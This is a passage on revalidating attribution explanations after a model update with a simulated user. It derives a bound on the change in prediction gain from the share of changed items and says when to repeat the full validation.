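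A lighter check can start from the fixed items. The researcher runs the updated model on them, recomputes the attributions, and counts the items on which anything in the simulated user's prompt, or the output to be predicted, has changed. If the simulated user always gives the same reply to the same prompt, only those items can affect the gain. Each item adds 1, 0 or −1 to the number of predictions gained, so a change to one item can shift that number by at most 2. Therefore

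change in gain ≤ 2 × share of items that changed.

If 2 per cent of items changed, a gain of 12 points is still at least 8, so there is no need to run the simulated user again. This bound works best for displays such as a quoted top sentence, which often stays the same after a small update. Exact numerical scores nearly always change a little, so the bound is useless for them. The bound also covers only the fixed items, so the check should include some new ones.

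If more items have changed, rerunning the simulated user on about 100 of them would detect the loss of a large gain but not a small one. Repeating the full validation makes sense when that check fails, when the attribution method has to change, or when a new generation replaces the analysed model. It is also worthwhile after a smaller update if people rely on the attributions for decisions where a mistake would be serious.
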